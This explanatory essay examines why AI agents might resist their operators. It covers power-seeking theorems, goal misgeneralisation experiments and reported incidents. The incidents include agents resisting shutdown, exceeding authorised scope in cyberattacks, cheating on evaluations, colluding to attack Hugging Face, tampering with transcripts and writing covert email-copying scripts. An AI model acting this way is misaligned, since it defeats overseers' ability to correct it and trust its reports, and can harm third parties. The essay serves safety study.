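The theorem compares two choices. If the futures available after the first choice include a copy of all the futures available after the second, with the states relabelled, then the first choice is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions. "Most" refers to a count of the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states. For example, a patient agent might have to end up permanently in one of three states, one of which is "off", with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Of the six ways to assign the rewards, two give "off" the highest reward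 and four give it to one of the other states, so staying on is optimal twice as often as shutting down. This ratio increases with the number of other states the agent can end up in.

This is a real result, and it doesn't depend on giving machines human instincts. But it applies to optimal policies, and the paper leaves the extension to trained systems for future work. The result is also based on counting reward functions in the abstract, whereas a hospital or an army would give a system a particular task. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents which give great weight to the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

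In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes the inference from the theorem to real behaviour. He imagines an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will shut itself down, even though most ways of reassigning its values among the states would favour staying on. Those reassignments are relevant only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values gives a preference for robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Training likewise makes some values much more likely than others, and the theorem does not model training.

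His second objection replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers can neutralise the threat by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same. But if the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter to the agent, it is hard to see why the number of states outside "off" should.

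Both objections seem right to me if the theorem is meant as a forecast, but neither defeats Russell's example, where the reward is fixed and there is no coffee in Dreamland.

### Whether useful things are worth pursuing

An objection in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also applies to Russell's robot. Gallow distinguishes between what is useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or acquire advanced technology, since doing so would delay the delivery.

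Gallow asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were a random draw from all possible desires. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its current desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and concludes that the case for expecting catastrophe is weak at best.

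This is less comforting for operators than it sounds, because a bias towards preserving desires is a bias against correction, and operators need to be able to correct a system as much as they need to be able to switch it off. Assigned tasks are also not drawn at random. The milk robot has no reason to hoard anything, but if someone reaches for its switch at the shop door and it can step aside in a second, doing so gets the milk delivered. Gallow's point about costs still holds, and it amounts to comparing pV with c.

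Thorstad adds that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that language models also have some of this breadth of goals. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

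One answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent with tools would do over several weeks. But the exchange points to a gap in the argument, which depends on the task being the only influence on the system's choices. Training on human writing gives a model many other influences, some of them helpful to operators. Thorstad mainly argues that no one has shown that AI agents are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Such behavior is more extreme than anything a hospital has to worry about, but an agent that hid one symptom from a nurse to avoid losing a patient would still be a serious problem.

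In the exchange where Russell posed his toy problem, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador raised objections. LeCun pointed out that the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought engineers would have to be extremely foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. Zador accepted that killing people might count as a solution, but only in the way that 642 and −638 solve the problem of finding two numbers that add up to 4. Real humans would retaliate, so killing them would be a considerable risk for the robot.

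Russell replied that companies give powerful systems the wrong objective all the time, citing Facebook, which he said maximised clicks. LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing this several years earlier. TurnTrout complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that "confusion hangs thick in the air". The confusion arose partly because Russell was defending a claim about what is optimal in a defined problem, while LeCun was predicting what engineers would build.

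LeCun's point about delivered coffee is a good one, but it is of limited use to operators, who mostly need to stop a system in the middle of a task, when its reason to continue is strongest. Some tasks, such as keeping a patient well, never finish. Even a limited goal can leave work to do after it is met. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep checking the count, and it will do so as long as another check has any value and it has nothing better to do. A small penalty for each check would stop this, so the outcome again depends on the penalty for continuing.

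### Four conditions, and the four systems

These arguments suggest four conditions under which a task by itself gives a system reason to resist its operators. The list combines arguments from the works above, none of which lists all four together. The verdicts in the table below are judgements rather than test results.

**The system represents that someone can stop it.** Its behaviour only has to be able to vary with signs that a stop is coming. It doesn't need a concept of death or even of a person. *Fetch the Coffee*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related distinction between a simple machine with a built-in coffee routine, which might at worst cause a minor scald, and the more general agent that people worry about.

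**It has actions that affect whether it is stopped.** These can be physical, such as destroying a tower, but a misleading message also counts.

**The system's score covers a long enough period.** Destroying the tower adds nothing to the score directly and helps only because later strikes count. A system scored only on its next action would have no reason to destroy it.

When developers select a system for outcomes alone, resisting its operators can improve its score. If the score also depends on how the system got its result, or on whether it accepted a veto, resistance may no longer help.

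A system that meets all four conditions still might not resist, since resisting may lose it more than it gains. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that not every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

| System | Represents a stop? | Can affect it? | Long stretch? | Outcomes alone? | Reason to resist from the task alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
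| Mammogram software | No, it receives only images | No, it only produces scores | No, each exam counts separately | Yes, if matching a label counts as an outcome | No |
| Harpy | No, it compares radar signals | No, it circles or dives | No, it follows a rule and earns no score | No, engineers wrote the rule | No |
| Follow-up agent | Yes, it deals with staff who can take over | Partly, through what it reports | Yes, care can last for weeks | Depends on its training | Possibly |
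| Strike-planning agent | Yes, a commander approves its plans | Partly, through the options it presents | Depends on the length of the operation | Depends on its training | Possibly |

The two fixed-function systems each fail several of the argument's conditions, so no small change would make it apply to them. Nothing in the images the mammogram software receives could indicate that a radiologist is about to switch it off, and no score it produces could prevent that. The Harpy can be impossible to stop after launch because it cannot receive an order, which is a grave danger but does not mean that it is evading its operators.

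By contrast, suppose a hospital judges the follow-up agent by how many patients complete their recovery under its care, and transfers patients to a nurse when their symptoms get worse. Each transfer then counts as a failure, and the agent could avoid some of them by describing a fever as "slightly warm" in its notes. To do this, it would need only the messages it already writes and the aim the hospital gave it.

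The hospital could count a transfer as a success, but an agent that scored as much for a transfer as for a recovery could transfer every patient, just as the drone could provoke vetoes. The hospital could also assign the agent for three days at a time. This would reduce what the agent could gain from any one misleading note, but the hospital would lose some of the continuity that made the agent attractive.

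The strike-planning agent has no weapons, so it can only influence the commander. If its developers trained it in war games that scored it on destroyed radars, it would have received no reward for a plan the commander rejected. Leaving a nearby clinic out of the summary would make the commander more likely to approve the plan. If the developers had also scored the agent on the completeness of its summaries, it would gain less from the omission, provided the scorers could tell that something was missing.

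For both agents, the condition about outcomes is the hardest to check. Success at tasks is only one of the things that shape a language model in training, and an operator can't tell from the agent's instruction how much that success contributed. An operator can learn more by testing how agents behave when someone tries to stop them.

Uncrewed combat aircraft fall between the two groups. A learned combat policy may control weapons, and developers may score it on the result of a whole fight. It would then meet the conditions about actions, duration and outcomes if its weapons could reach the equipment that carries a recall order. Whether the policy represents that order depends on the simulator. If nobody in the simulator ever calls off an attack, the policy can't learn to obey a recall or learn that avoiding one raises its score. If engineers add recalls to teach obedience, the policy could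 learn that ignoring them raises its score, unless the engineers also change the scoring.

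## Goals that training can produce without anyone assigning them

Training can give a system an unwanted goal even when its task gives it no reason to resist anyone. Training selects a network for its score, and many different rules of behaviour can earn the same one. Developers who wanted one rule may get another without noticing, because both produce the same behaviour on the training data. This could give a system an independent strategic goal, or cause one of several lesser failures that people often confuse with one another.

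In shortcut learning, a system relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has nothing to do with why the answer is right. Mammogram software would be doing this if it rated exams as suspicious because they came from a particular clinic's machine.

In specification gaming, a system scores well on the stated measure of success without doing what its operators intended. An example is the follow-up agent that calls a fever "slightly warm" to avoid a transfer that counts as a failure.

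In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns an aim that matches the intended one only in training, then competently pursues it in new conditions. Suppose developers reward the follow-up agent for patients' actual recovery, but every patient who recovered in training also had normal readings on her wearable device. The agent might learn to aim for normal readings. When a sensor slips, the agent could then coach the patient to move the device until the readings look normal.

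A hospital can stop the agent from playing down fevers by changing what counts as a failure, but that can't fix the agent that chases readings, because the hospital was already rewarding that agent for the right thing.

### Wrong cues in chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested how well neural networks trained to detect pneumonia at some hospitals work at others. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, 112,120 of them from the US National Institutes of Health. In several comparisons, the networks did worse on X-rays from an outside hospital than on new X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on. The networks could also identify very accurately which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the others.

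Software meant to detect pneumonia can score well above chance by recognising only which hospital an image came from. Researchers usually grade such software by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. If two hospitals each contributed 100 images, with 30 cases of pneumonia at one and a single case at the other, a program that simply gave every image from the first hospital a higher score would reach an AUC of about 0.78. Tested on images from either hospital alone, it would do no better than guessing.

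Some later studies found similar drops, though not always for the same reason. In 2023, *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* evaluated a model that its developers had already trained and tested, and found that its AUC for standard X-rays fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of images. The researchers considered immunisation, the patients' age and sex, the severity of disease, and a general failure to carry over to new data as possible causes. A falling score is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the model used one.

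Scores can also rise at a new site. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology*, from 2021, found AUCs 5 to 11% higher on outside images. The paper's explanation was that these images were probably easier cases, since human readers agreed on them more often. Even so, *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* concluded in 2024 that chest X-ray software often performs poorly when the data change. It adds that developers often overlook the problem because they test on images from the same population as their training images.

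When mammogram software of this kind misses a tumour, the error isn't evidence of a goal, even in the behavioural sense. The software only produces a score. If a radiologist overrules the score, the software doesn't try another way of getting the exam classed as harmless. If a technician removes the marking it relied on, its scores change, and it has no means of putting the marking back. Even if it misses the same type of tumour in thousands of women, it may only have a flaw in how it converts images to scores. A missile's learned target recognition could have the same sort of flaw, with the far worse result that it relies on a wrong cue and sends the missile into a bus.

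### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first experimental demonstrations of trained agents competently pursuing the wrong goal. One of them uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Throughout training, the coin was at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the trained agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

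"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022) describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right end anyway. Only getting the coin had been rewarded, but going right had earned the same points in training and was apparently easier to learn.

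The researchers' formal definition has two parts. In the new conditions, the agent has to earn a low reward, and its behaviour has to look more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of a mechanism without one. They write the second part as p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), where τ is the trajectory, the record of what the agent observed and did. The left side is the probability of that record averaged over all the goals an agent might have. The right side is the same average over "devices", policies that nobody has optimised for anything. If the left side is larger, an observer can ask which goal fits best:

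η(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) × η(R)

Here R is a possible goal, written as a reward function, and η(R) is how plausible it was before anyone watched the agent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer initially thinks an agent is equally likely to have the goal "go right" or "get the coin". On the training levels, an agent with either goal succeeds nine times in ten, so even a million successes would leave the odds unchanged. If the observer then moves the coin, an agent that goes right would run past it nine times in ten, and an agent that wants the coin would do so only one time in ten. After one missed coin, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of "go right", and after two they are 81 to 1. Two unusual levels distinguish the goals better than a million ordinary ones, which is a problem for a hospital whose only evidence about an agent is months of routine work.

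(Real cases are harder. Langosco and colleagues calculated these quantities explicitly only in a small grid world, and one natural way of defining p_agt is impractical to compute.)

Another of their games rewards an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. The researchers then reversed the ratio. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless and fetching them took time. Keys had been useful only as a means, like money or access in the theory of instrumental goals, but training had led the agent to pursue them even when they brought no further reward.

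Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze game, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. They reported that it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about the colour or the shape, which the reward did not specify.

More varied training can help an agent learn the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the CoinRun agent became much better at pursuing the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that generalised correctly after training only with coins on the right, though it kept learning on the altered levels without reward information.

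The 2% figure doesn't hold for other games. In the maze, where the target was cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. Varied training also requires designers to know what to vary. A hospital that has seen sensors slip can include slipped sensors in its simulations, but it won't think to remove a coincidence from them that nobody has noticed. Similarly, designers of a combat pilot program won't think to vary a habit shared by all its simulated opponents if they haven't noticed it.

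These were small networks in arcade-style games, with no operator to oppose. But they show that reinforcement learning does not always produce the assigned aim and no other. The Harpy does not have this problem because nobody trained it. Mammogram software can have a related fault, which is to rely on unreliable features, and Langosco and colleagues note that for systems trained on labelled examples it is difficult even to distinguish a failure of ability from a failure of aim.

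### How to tell a goal from an overdone task

Agents built on language models can act in many more ways than a character in a video game, so their misbehaviour is harder to classify. An agent that exceeds its task may have misread its instruction, understood it but pursued the task beyond its limits, or had an independent strategic goal. The record of a single incident often fits all three explanations, but they predict different results if testers change one thing and run the agent again. The simplified predictions below follow from the definitions.

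| What the testers change | Misread instruction | Over-pursued task | Independent strategic goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| They state the limit plainly | The overstepping stops | It may continue if it still helps with the task | It continues, perhaps less openly |
| They remove what the task gains from it, for example by accepting "this can't be done" as an answer | It stops | It stops | It continues |
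| They assign an unrelated task | It recurs only if the new instruction is also unclear | It takes whatever form helps with the new task | The same aim turns up again |

An agent that recognised the test could behave well until it was over, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

### Instructions that left room

In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would let themselves be shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the design. Each model worked through a series of questions, using a command to request the next one. Partway through, it learned that using the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. The testers counted it as resisting if it still answered later questions. They concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems in some situations,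 and may be hard to eliminate.

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied the same year that the instructions were ambiguous. The prompt included both a task and a shutdown that would prevent the model from finishing it, but didn't specify which took priority. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade maintains that some models interfered even when the prompt explicitly prohibited it, so ambiguity may not explain every run.

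*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also expresses reluctance to treat the findings as strong evidence about cases where both the request and the reasons for it are clear. Whether a system would resist shutdown when the result would be a catastrophe is a separate question.

Whoever is right about the wording, this design could hardly have revealed an independent goal, because resisting shutdown always let the model answer more questions, which was its assigned task. A shutdown announced after the last question would be more informative, because a model whose only goal was to finish the task would have no reason to avoid it.

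An agent can also lose a clear instruction from its working memory. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, when Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. It had followed the same routine for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. The rule about waiting was apparently lost while the software was compressing the mail to fit the model's memory, and the agent began deleting messages. It ignored her orders to stop, and she had to run to her computer. Afterwards it told her that it remembered the rule and had broken it, but this is poor evidence, since a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is true.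 A follow-up agent that accumulates weeks of messages about a patient could lose a doctor's instruction in the same way.

In other cases the operators had given the agent false information. Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models took actions on the open internet during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the agent with a real connection. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe. An agent that attacks a real company because it believes the company is a practice target may not have exceeded its instructions. An army would run the same risk if it told a planning agent that a test was an exercise but ran the test on a network with live connections.

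A British case is harder to classify. Over four days in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges, and agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of them. AISI counted 19 such actions, some aimed at real people and organisations, according to its technical paper as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. None of the actions succeeded. In the most serious, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a supply-chain attack, an attack on software that the real target relies on. AISI was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

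According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 actions, the prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, but hadn't told them how they could use it. That leaves some room for a misreading, but it is a stretch to read permission to download tools as permission to deceive a stranger, and AISI published a further inquiry in October under the heading "alignment failures".

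### Limits that were plain

The most systematic evidence of specification gaming in current models comes from cheating on tests. The Decoder reported AISI's results for five models on cybersecurity tasks that each had clear rules and a defined route to the solution. All five sometimes used shortcuts or broke the rules. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

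Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up.

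The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts. When they counted as failures, the horizon was about 11 hours. When they counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours, well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR didn't regard any of these figures as robust. It also cautioned that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. (OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, on the informal understanding that it was checking for confidential information.)

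A month later, OpenAI's own agents broke into another company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the episode. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires each agent to exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software. The instructions made clear that other routes wouldn't count. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the specified weakness, which would mean many agents had an impossible task.

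Those agents began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

To METR's investigators, the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, whereas The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's first account as a theft of solutions. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They didn't simply submit these answers, because they assumed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting them.

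This is hard to explain as a misread instruction. The agents discussed the restriction at length and went to great trouble to get around it. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part. However, agents on the board also sent each other requests and assignments, and may have treated these as instructions.

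Most of the evidence is consistent with the agents having pursued their task too far. This matches OpenAI's explanation in August, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, that the actions were "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. METR's reconstruction is limited, however, because its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and so much data that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they found were often unreliable.

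AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of material published by the research company Trajectory Labs and the research group Epoch AI, describes an October experiment in which Trajectory Labs gave agents another impossible task, this time deliberately. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, supposedly from a benchmark owned by Epoch, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. About 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website for confidential information. In three hours, Epoch recorded 36,411 requests to a test address it had set up and 487 messages to its staff. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

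These agents were told not to stop, though nobody told them to break into anything. The experimenters could see how much of the behaviour came from the order not to stop by running the same task and accepting "these problems don't exist" as an answer. An instruction like "Keep this patient well" doesn't require an agent to persist at any cost, but it has no stopping point either.

AISI varied the instructions when it tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its release in September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarises the results. The test took place entirely in simulation, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the task in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.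 Astra also created false identities to deceive developers and used them to argue against accurate security reviews.

AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly confine the task to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks. Unclear wording can't explain those runs, although it may explain some of the others.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. A person might make the same mistake in good faith, but in some runs Astra went ahead even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A strike-planning agent that treated an automated reply as a commander's consent would be dangerous even if it had no aim beyond the mission.

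AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. A model that has noticed signs of a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or be more careful because someone is probably watching. AISI concluded only that the model might attempt such behaviour outside a simulation.

OpenAI's assessment looks more favourable, reporting in its safety overview that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, because OpenAI was summarising a range of evaluations, while AISI drew on earlier incidents to test for one kind of failure. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model proposed the attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts, which would put pressure on any agent to try something else. Six days after releasing the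 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to it. According to the card, the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after its own tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico links the decision to the same sort of behaviour that AISI had found. The model may have exceeded its scope because it misread its instructions, took a task too far or had a contrary goal, and the press reports don't give enough detail to tell which. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that it has stricter safeguards against high-risk requests. These address misuse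 by users, which is a different problem from a model exceeding an honest user's request.

Agents also overstep outside tests of hacking ability. SmarterArticles describes an October 2026 study in which researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of several thousand test runs. The figure indicates how common the problem is, but it may combine minor oversteps with serious ones, and misunderstandings with deliberate breaches.

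### Behaviour that the assigned task does not explain

Some of what the agents did in July can't be explained as pursuing a task too far, because an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done it. METR found that some agents ran experiments to get results that would help others cheat, even though the experiments were likely to make them fail their own tasks. Coordinating agents sent out recruiters, who sometimes put considerable pressure on others to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

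There are less dramatic explanations for the agents' cooperation than a shared rebellion. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. Other agents had already seen an illegitimate answer and acted as though they had little to lose, because the scorer would disqualify them anyway. METR also says the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and one researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If that was the cause, it looks like goal misgeneralisation, since a tendency that served the operators in training led agents to help a group that was working around the operators in July.

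Of these cases, this one comes closest to an independent strategic goal. No operator had told the agents to find a cheat that would work for everyone, and they pursued that aim in violation of rules they had acknowledged. Nobody has established whether they would hold the aim across unrelated tasks. According to OpenAI, agents in training had communicated through such boards without permission as early as May, and agents went on breaking into the company's own systems after 13 July. Both facts raise the possibility of something more persistent, but METR's investigation did not cover them or how training had produced the behaviour.

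At least 20% of the agents METR examined also showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. In the cases METR saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. This is evidence for specification gaming rather than a campaign against the operators. But similar tampering in a hospital would leave a false record of a patient's care, regardless of whom the agent meant to fool.

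There is less evidence that models conceal things from people. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI told it about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR nevertheless found it reassuring that such behaviour was fairly overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. That reasoning depends on misbehaviour staying visible, and METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

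On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though no assigned task seems to have called for them. The agent wrote the scripts after a reset of its context, the working record of what it has been doing. Hindustan Times reports that it never ran them and sent no email. OpenAI says it suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour is linked to training that teaches models to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads.

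One set of unused scripts can't establish that an agent has a goal, but investigators could learn more by rerunning the agent many times from the same starting point. If the scripts appeared once in a thousand runs and had a different purpose each time, they would look like noise. If the agent kept trying to get the same information to the same recipient, even when it had unrelated work to do, the case for calling this an independent aim would be much stronger. METR has called for roughly this kind of investigation. According to The Decoder, it wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and, ideally with independent researchers, examine the "motives" behind the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced those motives.

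These agents were doing office, software or cybersecurity work rather than caring for patients or planning strikes, in several cases with safeguards deliberately switched off. The closest case to healthcare is one that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September, according to Help Net Security, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. The closest military experiments put language models in charge of fictional countries in war games, which test the models' judgement more than their obedience.

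A hospital could adapt the method by asking an agent that handles follow-ups to book a simulated patient an appointment that no clinic has available. The hospital could then see whether the agent reports the failure or records a booking that doesn't exist. If the agent invents a booking, the hospital could repeat the test with an explicit rule against false entries, and then again with "no appointment available" also counted as a success. An agent that stopped inventing bookings only in the last version would have understood the rule and broken it to raise its score.

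## Designs that limit what a system aims at

Several proposed designs are meant to keep a system from aiming at anything beyond its task. Some take away its power to act. Others give it goals it can finish, make it choose less aggressively among its options, or change what developers reward in training. The older proposals mostly assume that developers can decide what a system aims at, and the game-playing agents that collected useless keys are a reason to doubt this. The designs also tend to make systems slower or less capable, or to require more staff time, which matters to institutions that wanted autonomy to save time.

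### Tools instead of agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a group that researched the dangers of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He complained that the group had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

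Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings and look again. Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely effects and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all existing software, and that people should by default picture advanced AI as working this way too.

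He distinguished a tool from an agent confined in a box, which would have aims that its keepers had to contain. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deception, because it has no instruction to bring about a result.

This argument is convincing when programmers wrote the reporting step themselves, but less so when a model learned to write its reports from a score that depended on how people reacted to them. Suppose a strike plan would destroy eight radars if the commander approved it. He approves it 50% of the time if the summary mentions a nearby clinic, and 90% of the time if it doesn't. A planning agent that earns one point per destroyed radar would average 4 points if it mentioned the clinic and 7.2 if it misled him by leaving the clinic out, even though it only gives advice.

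In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) suggests avoiding this by optimising advice for the results it would have if followed. The plan above then scores 8 with either summary. The agent gains nothing by either hiding or mentioning the clinic, so developers would have to reward complete summaries separately. They would also need a simulator good enough to estimate what a rejected plan would have achieved.

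The best-known reply to Karnofsky is that tool AIs won't stay tools. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes an economic argument and a technical one for this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The economic argument is that human involvement slows a system down. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the whole system more than twice as fast. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

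The technical argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to examine, how long to compute and which data to learn from. AlphaGo first learned Go by predicting the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

The economic argument has held up well. Amazon sells clinics an agent that books appointments, whereas a tool closer to Karnofsky's proposal would list free slots. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

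The technical argument has less bearing on safety than it seems to. Gwern's "actions" include a network's choice of which part of an image to process most closely. Mammogram software can do this and still have no way to affect anything except a score. A system that acted in a simulator during training also doesn't need to act in the world afterward. Self-play made AlphaGo better at Go without giving it access to anything but the board.

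*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could become an agent. A planning tool looks for the most effective use of its controller's resources, which include the AI itself. If a commander asks how best to suppress an air defence network, a capable tool might recommend that the commander let it control the drones directly. The advice might be correct, which would make it harder to refuse.

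### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler accepts that people will want systems that act, but thinks they can get everything they want from a large collection of systems with bounded tasks, which he calls comprehensive AI services. His example is translation, where the system's task ends once it has translated the text it was given. Such a system might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but this doesn't give it any goal beyond translating the next text. Drexler treats the development of new services as a separate service, so a translation system doesn't have to be able to improve itself.

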